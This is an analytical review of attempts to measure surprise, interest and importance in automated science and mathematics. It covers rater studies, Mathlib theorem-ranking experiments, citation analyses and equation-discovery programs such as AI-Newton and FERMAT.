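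| Reward used in the search | Surprising to raters | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's answer on surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's answer on interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's answer on usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring surprise by how a model's beliefs change worked about six times as well as asking the model whether it was surprised.

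The figure of 0.67 reflects an unexplained error or omission. The results for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the data are 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62, and an average over all the raters can't be higher than the average in every group. These figures did not change in the revision of February 2026. The discrepancy is far too small to affect the comparison with the other rewards, but the true figure may be a little under two-thirds.

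Agarwal and colleagues overstate their raters' expertise by calling them domain experts. They recruited the raters through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies, and required a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical or scientific field. A rater could be "not familiar at all" with the dataset and its subject. The median rater spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, or about a minute on each.

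Raters marked how far they believed each hypothesis, on a scale from false to true, and were not asked whether anything was surprising. A finding presumably counted as surprising if the test contradicted the rater's belief. If so, a rater guessing at random would be surprised half the time, so the raters did worse than guessing on the findings selected by Bayesian surprise.

The program may have found real exceptions to what people expect, or its datasets may have been too small to reveal the expected effects. Most of the surprising findings were hypotheses that the model rated as probably true before the test and doubtful afterwards. In one published example, the program used data from 80 brain donors to test whether education and the stage of Alzheimer's disease interact in predicting the donors' last scores on a cognitive test. It found no sign of an interaction. With so few donors, this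 is weak evidence that none exists, yet a reader who had expected one would count as surprised.

### Why interest and usefulness did not vary

Ratings of interest and usefulness hardly differ among the four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the two terms have no clear meaning and that automatic versions of them are unlikely to help guide a search. A less favorable interpretation is that searching for surprise finds surprising results but doesn't make them more important.

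Neither conclusion follows from these ratings, because the raters seem to have judged the hypotheses without seeing the results. They had to say whether "knowing the truth value" of a hypothesis could be useful, which makes sense only if they did not yet know it. But Bayesian surprise depends on the result. Raters who had not seen the data would rate "Married people save more" the same whether the data confirmed or refuted it, so their rating cannot show whether the refutation was a valuable finding.

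The four searches were also similar, since each used a language model instructed to think of a "creative and interesting" experiment. All the average ratings are well above the midpoint of the scale. Raters saw no deliberately dull hypotheses for comparison, such as one about the number of grains in a heap of sand, and the ratings might have varied more if they had.

Small changes to the questionnaire would make a better test. It already records what each rater believes, so researchers could ask again after showing the result and calculate each rater's information gain. They could then ask how interesting and how useful the finding was. If ratings of interest rose with information gain but ratings of usefulness did not, that would support the view that the measure selects surprising results without selecting important ones.

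### Ratings of mathematics problems

There is better evidence that ratings of interest have a stable meaning. As described earlier, when a group of crowdworkers rated contest problems, the average ratings from one half of the group predicted much of the variation in the other half's averages. Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people for this experiment and asked them to think about each problem for at least a minute, then rate how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100. The 18 problems included altered versions of contest problems, with larger numbers or extra steps, and one deliberately dull question, "What is 28 + 13?"

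Interest was related to difficulty but was not the same thing. For the average participant, difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest.

Mishra and colleagues compared people's interest ratings with those of 12 language models, but did not test information gain or compression progress. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, so some models predicted a group of people about as well as another group of people did. However, difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings.

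The models also gave a narrower range of opinions than people did. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one set of ratings would have to move, on average, to match another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Single models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings, but a mixture of four models was only 9.1 points away. Mixing models is therefore a reasonable way to imitate a human panel, at least for problems of this kind.

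How long a reasoning model thinks before giving its rating is one measure in the study that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On the easier contest problems, the models thought longer about problems they rated as interesting than about those they rated as dull. This pattern disappeared for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Since the same models hardly distinguished interest from difficulty, the longer thinking may have been a response to difficulty.

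The most important result for automated research is that language models became poor judges of what people would like when the problems were written by models. Three models produced 90 problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand. New participants gave the rest average ratings of about 59 to 63 out of 100, with no significant difference between the three models. The best language model accounted for only about 11% of the variation in these ratings, and a model's success with human-written problems did not predict its success with model-written ones.

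The drop may be partly because small differences are harder to predict. The models were meant to write interesting problems, so the results probably varied less in interest than a set that included 28 + 13. But a machine that generates its own problems would need to make these fine distinctions. A language model's borrowed sense of what is interesting seems least reliable in making them, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber feared, although nobody has shown that compression progress would do better on the same problems.

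### Judging a finding before its consequences

Ratings can show that a measure rewards things nobody finds interesting. If a measure scored 28 + 13 above a good contest problem, we could reject it without asking experts. Ratings are also useful for comparing two measures on the same findings, if the raters know the results and understand the field.

Ratings are much weaker evidence of importance, because people give them before the consequences are known. Dubey and Griffiths recall that in 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from a holiday and saw that mould in a dirty dish was keeping the surrounding bacteria away. A colleague could have said that day whether the observation was surprising, and perhaps whether it was interesting, but could only have guessed how useful it would be, because penicillin did not yet exist as a drug. Someone who spends a minute on a hypothesis about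 fish or household savings and then uses a slider to rate whether it will be useful to science is also guessing.

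## What mathematicians and scientists single out

Mathematicians also show what they value when they choose which theorems to announce as main results, name or put on lists of landmarks, and scientists do so when they choose which papers to cite. Many of these choices come years after the result, when people know more about its consequences than a rater with a questionnaire could. Researchers can test a purpose-free measure by calculating it for a large collection of results and checking whether the ones people singled out score higher.

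Researchers often use the AUROC to summarise how well a measure's scores match what people singled out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen result that people singled out scores higher than a randomly chosen one they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A figure well below 0.5 means the measure tends to rank the singled-out results below the others.

### Main results, lists and names

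Gangloff ran this test on Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the proof-checking program Lean. Its contributors have written 237,115 theorems by hand and marked 3,205 of them as main results. Some theorems appear on one of four curated lists, such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems", and 1,684 have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three groups overlap little, and only about 230 theorems are both main results and named.

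For each theorem, Gangloff measured 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof, the number of layers of earlier results beneath the theorem, and how improbable the statement is according to a language model when a placeholder replaces the theorem's name. Gangloff then combined the features into a "profile", using weights fitted to people's choices in one part of the library and tested on another. All comparisons are between theorems in the same subfield.

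| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of earlier results beneath the theorem | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Surprisal of the statement | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Profile of all 15 features | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model's opinion of the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

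The two best single measures in the table give high scores to theorems that have short statements but long proofs, or that depend on many earlier results. Neither measure refers to a user, and both do clearly better than chance. But the profile does much better than either, so no single measure captures what these mathematicians select.

The profile is not a purpose-free definition, because its weights come from what people chose, even though its features are defined without reference to a user. A machine with no record of those choices could calculate every feature but would lack the weights that set how much each one counts, and even whether it counts for or against a theorem.

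An AUROC of 0.78 is also less useful for selection than it sounds, because only one theorem in 74 is a main result. If the scores of main results and other theorems follow bell curves of the same width, only about one in seven of the theorems in the profile's top 1% would be main results. Some of the others may be interesting theorems that nobody marked.

When the language model also saw the proofs, it did about as well as the profile on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff doubts that it only memorized famous statements, because its lead was about the same on a list of undergraduate topics as on lists of landmarks. More likely, it learned which results people teach and survey, something a theorem's structure does not show.

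### Compression and surprise on their own

One of the measures of later use is close to compression progress. If u proofs in the library use a theorem, stating it once instead of repeating its proof each time saves

(u − 1) × length of proof − length of statement.

A theorem with a 200-symbol proof and a 20-symbol statement saves 1,980 symbols if 11 proofs use it. Gangloff tested this saving together with four other measures of later use, such as the number of proofs that use the theorem. As a group they scored only 0.58 to 0.63, and adding them to the profile changed its AUROC by at most 0.003. This is evidence against using savings to pick out theorems, although the saving alone might do better or worse than the group. A routine lemma about rearranging sums can shorten thousands of proofs without anyone thinking of it as a main result.

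For definitions, by contrast, later use was the best predictor of what people single out. Mathlib's contributors marked 2,735 of their 43,306 definitions as main ones, and later use predicted these choices better (0.68) than the features available at the start (0.61) or the language model's assessments (0.55). People seem to value a definition for what it lets them do afterwards, which is closer to the idea behind compression progress. This is difficult to know in advance. Once Gangloff accounted for how much the library already used a definition, its other features did not help predict its later use.

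Surprisal did worse than chance on two of the three groups, theorems on a curated list and named theorems. In about 70% of pairs in each group, the listed or named theorem had lower surprisal under a general language model than the theorem it was compared with. Surprisal barely distinguished main results from the theorems they were compared with. The pattern was the same but weaker for a model trained to write formal proofs.

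Famous theorems may have low surprisal even with their names hidden, because the model was trained on many similar statements. Routine lemmas may have high surprisal because they contain odd technical conditions that nobody would guess. In both cases, surprisal measures how unexpected the wording is, not how much the result changes anyone's beliefs.

Information gain might not be much better at identifying the results mathematicians value. Most number theorists already believed Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so the proof barely changed their confidence in it. Mathematicians valued the proof for its methods and because attempts to prove the theorem had failed for more than three centuries. Gangloff notes that none of the 15 features records how long a problem has been open.

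### One set of weights for many mathematicians

If people valued theorems for quite different reasons, no single measure could match all their choices. Gangloff therefore fitted one set of weights to all three groups of theorems and compared it with weights fitted to each group separately. For main results, the AUROC was 0.758 with the common weights and 0.783 with the separate ones. Since chance is 0.5, the common weights kept 91% (0.258/0.283) of the separate weights' improvement over chance. They kept 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

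Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, so algebraists and probabilists do not seem to differ in what they value, at least as far as these features measure it. Individual mathematicians do have stable tastes, judging by the results that 500 prolific authors stated in their introductions, but the differences between them are small compared with what they share.

Weights fitted to Mathlib also predicted, without refitting, which theorems in Metamath, a library built on a different logic, belong to the "100 theorems". They did so almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (AUROC 0.77 against 0.78). They failed on Metamath's named results that are not named after a person (AUROC 0.42), many of which are elementary laws such as the commutative law. Such laws are easy to prove and depend on few earlier results, so a measure that favours long proofs and many layers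 of dependencies ranks them below ordinary theorems, although mathematicians use them constantly.

Agreement between separate communities is some evidence that the theorems themselves share something people respond to. But mathematicians have a common education and canon, and Gangloff accepts that they may have learned together to value the same things.

The features were much weaker on ordinary research papers. Gangloff took 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which results appeared in their introductions. Features of the statement scored 0.53, features of the proof 0.63 and the language model 0.67. This test was harder because it compared those results with other theorems and propositions in the same paper, and because informal proofs leave out many of the results they rely on.

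The profile also predicted later choices better than chance. It gave high ranks to theorems that curators added to Mathlib's lists up to two and a half years afterwards. It scored 0.57 at predicting which results later papers would cite by number, but the original authors' own emphasis predicted this better, at 0.63.

### Telling a theorem from its dull variants

A machine that writes its own mathematics will produce many versions of the same theorem. To test whether the profile could pick out the version people kept, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of known theorems. An automated prover then checked which variants were true. This produced 1,467 groups, each with one known theorem among typically six candidates.

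The profile ranked the real theorem first in 55% of groups, but nearly all of this success came from one kind of feature, the surprisal of a statement given the text before it in its file. That text was written to lead up to the real theorem, so it revealed the answer. Without these features, the profile chose the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice.

Even that small advantage probably came from detecting how the language model writes variants. Gangloff then removed another clue, the number of arguments in each statement, and tested the profile on an unseen type of variant. The profile did only slightly better than chance against weaker versions and generalisations, and it ranked special cases above the real theorem in 84% of pairs. So although the profile can separate an important theorem from a routine lemma, it cannot reliably pick out the theorem from its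 dull variants.

### Mathematics as the part that compresses

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) start from a theory of what mathematicians value rather than from a list of features. They argue that human mathematics is the small part of all valid deductions that people can compress by naming ideas and building new ideas from the named ones.

Aksenov and colleagues take the ordinary way of writing numbers as their model. Writing 999,999 as a row of ones takes 999,999 symbols. If we also have symbols for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, it takes nine of each, or 54 symbols. A few new names therefore greatly shorten every large number. They prove that this works because the order of the ones does not matter. When order matters, a comparably small set of names can shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor.

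They then measured about 464,000 elements of Mathlib. An element's "wrapped" length is the number of tokens in its written definition or proof. Its "unwrapped" length is the number of basic symbols left after repeatedly replacing every name with its definition or proof. Each further layer of names roughly doubled the unwrapped length, while the typical wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens. The longest element unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This pattern resembles the model based on place notation, not the one in which order matters.

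Aksenov and colleagues also give a reason to think that most valid deductions do not compress like this. A logical formula with many variables may have no assignment that makes it true. Computer scientists believe that, for a typical formula of this kind, every proof of that fact is extremely long. The statement is easy to write, but no clever definition would make the proof short.

These measurements show that Mathlib is deeply nested, but not that nesting makes mathematics valuable. Someone could define a₁ as two ones, a₂ as two copies of a₁, and so on for 300 lines. Every line would be equally short and each layer would double the unwrapped length, just as in Mathlib, but the construction would be worthless. Comparing Mathlib with a library of dull theorems would be a stronger test.

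To guide automated exploration, Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores:

reductive compression = unwrapped length / wrapped length

deductive compression = wrapped length of proof / wrapped length of statement.

The ratio of a theorem's unwrapped length to its length in tokens can be huge for trivial facts. Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal takes eight tokens and unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, a ratio of about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The ratio is this high because the theorem mentions a number system with an elaborate construction, to which the theorem adds almost nothing.

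Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample to the second score. For any number k, consider the theorem that a consistent formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A short expression can name an enormous k, so the theorem can be short even though its proof must be at least roughly √k symbols long. The score can therefore be arbitrarily large, but there is one such theorem for every k, and few people would find each one interesting.

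They say the problem arises because the score doesn't account for a theorem's role in the rest of mathematics. Their remedy adapts PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. It models a reader who usually moves from a theorem to one of the results it uses, but sometimes jumps to a new theorem, favoring those with high compression scores. The new score is the share of time the reader spends at each theorem, so a result scores highly if other high-scoring results depend on it. Someone still has to choose how often the reader jumps and how to combine the two compression scores.

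Aksenov and colleagues did not compare any of these scores with human judgments, and say that such a study "remains to be done". Gangloff later did part of it. The proof-to-statement ratio in the table, which is nearly the same as deductive compression, scored 0.67 to 0.69. The fully unwrapped size of a proof, which is close to the numerator of the first formula, scored 0.71 to 0.72. Compression of this kind is therefore a moderately good guide to what mathematicians single out. The refined score is still untested, but ordinary PageRank was among the measures of later use that added nothing to the profile.

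### Surprising combinations in science

Outside mathematics, researchers have mostly tested surprise against citations. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that predicts which topics scientists will combine next year. It places each keyword in an abstract space based on past papers, and assigns higher probability to combinations of keywords that are close together and popular. A paper's surprise is the surprisal of its combination. They calculated this separately for a paper's keywords, which they call its content, and the journals it cites, which they call its context.

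They analysed about 10 million biomedical papers published up to 2000 and defined a hit as a paper among the 10% most cited of its year. Papers with the most surprising content were twice as likely as average to be hits, and those with the most surprising context were four times as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. They found a similar pattern in physics. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely to be hits.

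A paper can be surprising in one way but not another. One of the 15 most cited papers of all time describes a program for searching protein and DNA databases, and it became important as a tool. Its context was more surprising than that of 97% of papers, but its content was more surprising than that of only 15%.

Nobel prize-winning papers had unusually surprising content, but their context was less surprising than average. A measure of context surprise would therefore seem excellent if we tested it on citations but poor if we tested it on Nobel prizes. Shi and Evans suggest that the communities that award prizes undervalue work from outside their own field.

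These results also depend on peer review, because Shi and Evans could study only published papers. They tested their model by comparing real combinations of keywords with random ones, and in biomedicine it gave the real combination a higher probability in 98% of pairs. This is good evidence for the model, but it also means that a random list of keywords is nearly always more surprising than a real paper. Surprise can help to rank papers after reviewers have removed the nonsense, but an automated system that picked the most surprising of all possible combinations would mostly pick nonsense.

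This may also explain why surprise and interest are related in opposite ways in Mathlib and in journals. Most theorems in Mathlib are routine lemmas, and a surprising one may just be awkward. But somebody has already judged every paper in a journal to be worth publishing.

*Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, an earlier study of 17.9 million papers, found that the papers with the greatest impact mostly combined existing work in very conventional ways but added a few unusual combinations. Papers of this type were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. A measure that only adds up surprise would miss the importance of the conventional combinations.

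### Breakthroughs and retractions

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the surprise of the text itself. They used language models to score the abstracts of about two million papers published after the models' training data ended. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. The following averages all come from one model:

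| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Review articles | 8.97 |
| Original research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| Papers linked to *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |
| Papers that scientists nominated as surprising | 13.20 |

Perplexity distinguishes celebrated papers from ordinary ones, and it is higher for papers that scientists call surprising. But retracted papers have almost the same perplexity as celebrated ones, and Zhang and Evans conclude that "surprise alone is insufficient" to predict success. High-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals.

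In the natural and social sciences, average early citations first rose with perplexity and then fell sharply. Within the most prestigious journals, more surprising papers received fewer citations. In the arts and humanities, citations fell as perplexity rose, and surprising papers were less likely to appear in prestigious journals.

Timing may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. The papers that Zhang and Evans scored had at most about two years to collect citations, whereas those in the 2023 study had many more. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews earlier findings that novel papers are less likely to be highly cited in the short term, and that citation counts for novel combinations are lower on average but more variable. Zhang and Evans also measure something different from the 2023 study, since an abstract can describe an unusual combination of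 topics in familiar language.

Citations also vary with the kind of novelty. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) found no significant relationship between introducing a new topic and citations over five years. New topics seemed to bring more citations only when other researchers took them up. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to classify 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications* and found that those new only in their results received more citations than those new in theory, method and results together. The study suggests that citations may understate the value of some kinds of novelty.

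### Filling gaps between ideas

Luo and Evans (2026), in *Filling holes in science draws collective attention*, tested a measure that depends on the shape of existing knowledge. They placed the concepts of 19 disciplines in an abstract space where concepts that researchers often use together are close. They looked for three kinds of gaps in this space. The simplest lies between two concepts, and a paper can close it by using both. The second is a ring of connected concepts around an empty region, which a paper closes by joining three concepts at once. The third is a hollow shell, which a paper closes by joining four.

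The researchers calculated the share of papers closing a gap that were among the 20% most cited in their field and year, then divided it by the same share for all papers.

| Concepts joined at once | Empirical sciences | Formal and design fields |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Three | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| Four | 2.6 times | 0.9 times |

The empirical group includes psychology and geology, and the other group includes mathematics, economics and philosophy. The last row is less certain because the calculation was too demanding for six large disciplines, so the empirical figure is based on only four fields.

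Mathematicians therefore do not seem to give extra credit for joining many distant ideas at once. Gangloff similarly found that theorems in Mathlib were more likely to be singled out if their proofs drew on several subfields, but the distance between the subfields made no difference. A purpose-free measure of distance would thus need a different weight in mathematics than in psychology, and that weight would have to come from outside the measure.

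On average, researchers had filled 73.5% of gaps between two concepts but only 0.2% of the harder gaps, which involve four. The unfilled four-concept gaps could hold a huge number of neglected discoveries, or most of them could be pointless combinations. Citations can't show which is true, because they exist only for the gaps that somebody chose to fill.

### Choosing an audience to surprise

In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) argue that scientists should deliberately aim for surprise. They imagine two students' dissertations with the same experiments, data and findings, one written for a field that already expects the findings and the other for a field that does not. They consider the second dissertation more valuable because its readers learn more.

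Information gain depends on the observer's beliefs, so an author can raise a finding's score without changing the finding, by looking for the readers who least expect it. Evans and colleagues recognise this danger and answer that the more surprising an author makes a claim sound, the stronger and more varied the evidence must be, ideally from independent methods, datasets and researchers.

That is sound advice, but it adds a requirement that is not part of surprise. It also gives replication more weight than their criticism of papers that confirm readers' expectations might suggest. In the earlier example of 500 hypotheses, a successful replication provided more information than the original finding.

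### Why citations and lists are imperfect evidence

Whether a result is cited or listed depends partly on things other than how interesting it is. Gangloff points out that people cite and name the work of well-known authors more often, that a theorem is usually named after whoever proved it first, and that a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. Researchers may also cite a dull technical lemma often because their proofs need it. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* adds that citations vary between fields, are affected by social and institutional pressures, and do not fully capture originality or practical relevance.

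Some of these distortions could produce the effects that researchers attribute to surprise. A paper that draws on several fields has more potential readers than one that draws on a single field. Zhang and Evans found that more surprising papers in the sciences attract citations from a wider range of disciplines. Part of the advantage of surprising combinations may therefore come from a larger audience, even if individual readers don't find the papers more valuable.

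Comparing several records helps because each is distorted in different ways. Fame affects names and citations more than it affects which theorems a contributor marks as the main results of a file. The preference for theorems with short statements and long proofs appears in all three groups of theorems in Mathlib, so fame alone is unlikely to explain it.

A measure gets no credit in this kind of comparison for finding something that everyone missed. If a valuable theorem appears only as a lemma in a paper that hardly anyone reads, a measure that correctly ranks it highly loses points.

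## Programs that rediscover known laws and concepts

Lists and citations cover only results that people already have. Researchers can also give a program raw data, have it search for the shortest accurate description, and see whether it finds a law that people consider important. If it does so without being told which law to look for, that is good evidence that compression and importance go together.

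### Laws of motion in bits

An early example is the "AI Physicist" in Wu and Tegmark's *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (2018). They simulated a ball moving through "mystery worlds" whose regions had different laws of motion, with gravity, springs, electric and magnetic fields, and bouncy walls. The program received only the ball's successive positions. It had to divide each world into regions and find a formula for each one, minimizing the total number of bits needed for the formulas and their prediction errors. This criterion is a form of minimum description length.

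A whole number m takes log₂(1 + |m|) bits, and a fraction m/n takes log₂((1 + |m|)n). Any other number takes roughly the number of bits needed to write it to a fixed precision, usually 2⁻³². The fraction 3/2 therefore takes 3 bits, while 1.4999917 takes about 33. When the program has fitted a number like 1.4999917, it tries a nearby simple fraction and keeps the fraction if the total number of bits falls.

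In one region, the program had learned to predict each position from the previous two, with a formula that contained ten numbers such as 1.99999999 and −0.99999994. It replaced eight of them with 2, −1 and 0. The formula shrank from 212.7 bits to 55.6, and the errors took slightly fewer bits too. For horizontal motion the result was

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + 0.010882.

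The ball's velocity changes by the same amount at each step, as a falling object's does. The program found the same form with different constants elsewhere and merged these cases into one general law.

The AI Physicist solved 92.5% of 40 worlds, where solving a world meant getting every whole number and fraction in its laws exactly right. An ordinary neural network of similar size solved none. But the AI Physicist did not exactly solve any of a harder set of worlds, which contained a chaotic double pendulum. Wu and Tegmark call their goal "quite limited".

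### Checking every short formula

Most programs that search for equations try formulas partly at random, so they can miss the best one. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, instead generated every formula of up to ten symbols that they could build from one variable, adjustable constants and six operations. This gave 5.2 million formulas, of which about 134,000 were really different. They fitted these to the data and ranked them by

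description length = misfit + k log₂ n + bits for the constants.

The misfit is the surprisal of the data under the fitted formula. The formula has k symbols of n kinds, so its symbols take k log₂ n bits in total. The researchers round the constants, as in the record of 1,000 answers, and this adds about 0.7 bits to the misfit per constant.

The method works well on clean data. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, a review by Desmond (2025), describes a test on 100,000 points without noise. The best formula was θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₁ fitted as 0.3989 and θ₀ as 0.6065. These values are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which make the formula the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Only one of five other equation-finding programs found the bell curve, in a longer form.

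Real data gave a different result. Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate from ageing galaxies, and separately to 1,590 supernovae. Cosmologists describe the expansion with the Friedmann equation,

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³,

where H is the expansion rate and x is the factor by which expansion has stretched the light on its way to us. The two constants stand for dark energy and matter. For the galaxies, the shortest description was H² = θx². For the supernovae it was H² = θxˣ, which has no obvious physical meaning. More than 30 formulas beat the Friedmann equation on each dataset.

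Written out with multiplication signs, θx² has five symbols of three kinds and takes 5 × log₂ 3, or about 7.9 bits. The Friedmann equation has nine symbols of four kinds and takes 18 bits, about 10 more. Their total description lengths also differ by about 10 bits, so θx² has the lower total almost entirely because its formula is shorter.

The Friedmann equation may still be correct. The competing formulas give nearly the same values over the range astronomers have measured, so more data could favour it. Desmond reports a similar problem with the motions of stars and gas in galaxies. When the researchers simulated data from a known formula, the best-ranked formulas still lacked one of its basic properties. The shortest description of limited, noisy data may therefore not be the law that produced them.

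In a third case, the result depended on the choice of language. Cosmologists think that the early universe went through a brief burst of expansion called inflation, but they have only three measured numbers to test theories of what drove it. The search ranked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) highest as a formula for the energy behind inflation, which Desmond considers unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. He and his colleagues then gave shorter codes to combinations of symbols that are common in a catalogue of physicists' theories of inflation, and the search produced more plausible formulas. But no observation has confirmed most of the theories in the catalogue, so the codes reflect physicists' taste as well as their knowledge.

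### Finding concepts as well as laws

Newer systems also invent the quantities that appear in their laws. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave their system, *AI-Newton*, 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping surfaces. It started with only times, positions and lengths. It defined velocity as the rate at which position changes, and a ball's mass as how far the ball stretches a standard spring when hung from it.

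AI-Newton extends its laws from simple cases to harder ones. In collisions between balls, it found that total kinetic energy stays the same. This law fails when a spring is attached, so the system searched for a simple term that would restore it and found the energy stored in the spring. It then added terms for gravity and arrived at the general law of conservation of energy. In some runs it also defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. It found that this always gave the same value as its first definition and kept only one of them. Physicists call the two quantities inertial and gravitational mass, and their equality is itself an important fact.

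The system favours short theories because it discards any law that follows from simpler ones, though it does not calculate a total description length. On average it ended with about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and conservation of energy. It also recovered the law of gravitation.

*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) proposes Chain of Symbolic Regression, which also works in steps. The method is meant for laws with several layers of interacting parts. Ordinary equation searches struggle with these laws because the number of possible formulas grows quickly.

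### Accurate prediction without a short law

A model can also predict very well without containing the law that people would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter neural network on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems outside its training data.

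In Newton's theory, a planet's future path depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its sun. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on this state when it learned a new task. They made 100 small datasets, each labelling orbits with a number calculated from the state by a simple formula. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. A network that relied on the state should make similar predictions for similar states. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical states.

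They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They ran an equation search on its predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The exact formulas mean little, because an equation search will fit some formula to any set of predictions. The comparison with a simple predictor given the true state is more informative, since the same search recovered Newton's law from that predictor's predictions in all five samples.

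A measure based on saved bits would hardly penalise the network for lacking Newton's law. The network's training data contained 20 billion numbers, each with about 7,000 possible values, and would take about 255 billion bits to store uncompressed. The network takes about 3.5 billion bits, at 32 bits per parameter. If Newton's law predicted the data equally well, replacing the network with the law would save less than 2% of the uncompressed size, so the network would already account for most of the possible compression progress. The law's advantage would grow if the observer's history also included forces, tides and falling objects, because one short law would then replace several large predictors.

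*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the failure of Vafa's network. That network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

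When given 100 past positions, the network represented the size and shape of each planet's elliptical orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When given only two, it represented forces, which could be recovered almost perfectly from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. But the network that used ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, because averaging over many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Choosing by prediction accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

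The researchers tried a limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also had to know about forces to look for them inside the network. Their result shows that a general-purpose network can learn something like Newton's law under a simple restriction, but someone who didn't know the law would have had less reason to choose that restriction. Kepler's ellipses are also a celebrated scientific result, so a network that finds them has failed only if the goal was Newton's law.

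### Concepts in number theory and finite fields

Programs have been inventing mathematical concepts since the 1970s, when AM explored elementary mathematics using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn such rules instead. Its system, FERMAT, starts with a few concepts and builds new ones by combining them, fixing one of their variables, or requiring that a suitable number exist. For example, "x divides y" means that x × z = y for some number z. FERMAT can also form conjectures and send them to an automated prover.

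The number of possible concepts grows so fast that FERMAT needs a score to decide which ones to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write short programs that compute this score. Over 64 rounds, they kept the best programs and had the model modify them. In one version, the model also collected useful pieces of successful programs for reuse.

A scoring program earned one point each time it led FERMAT to an item on a human-made list. The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. Another list had 67 items about a finite field with 27 elements, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The table shows the average number of items FERMAT found in a one-minute run.

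| Score that guides the search | Number theory from zero, "next number" and equality | Number theory from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of hand-written scores | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Learned score | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Learned score with reusable pieces | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

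The best learned scores yielded 1.2, 2.8 and 2.1 times as many items as the best hand-written one. It is unclear whether reusing pieces made a difference, because the results varied widely over only four runs.

FERMAT reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors from the smallest starting set. It reached powers and prime numbers from basic arithmetic. In the finite field, it defined the sum of three copies of an element but did not conjecture that this sum is always zero. It found few of the listed conjectures, with a best average of 13% of the number theory list. The learned scores could be too high for simple concepts such as equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

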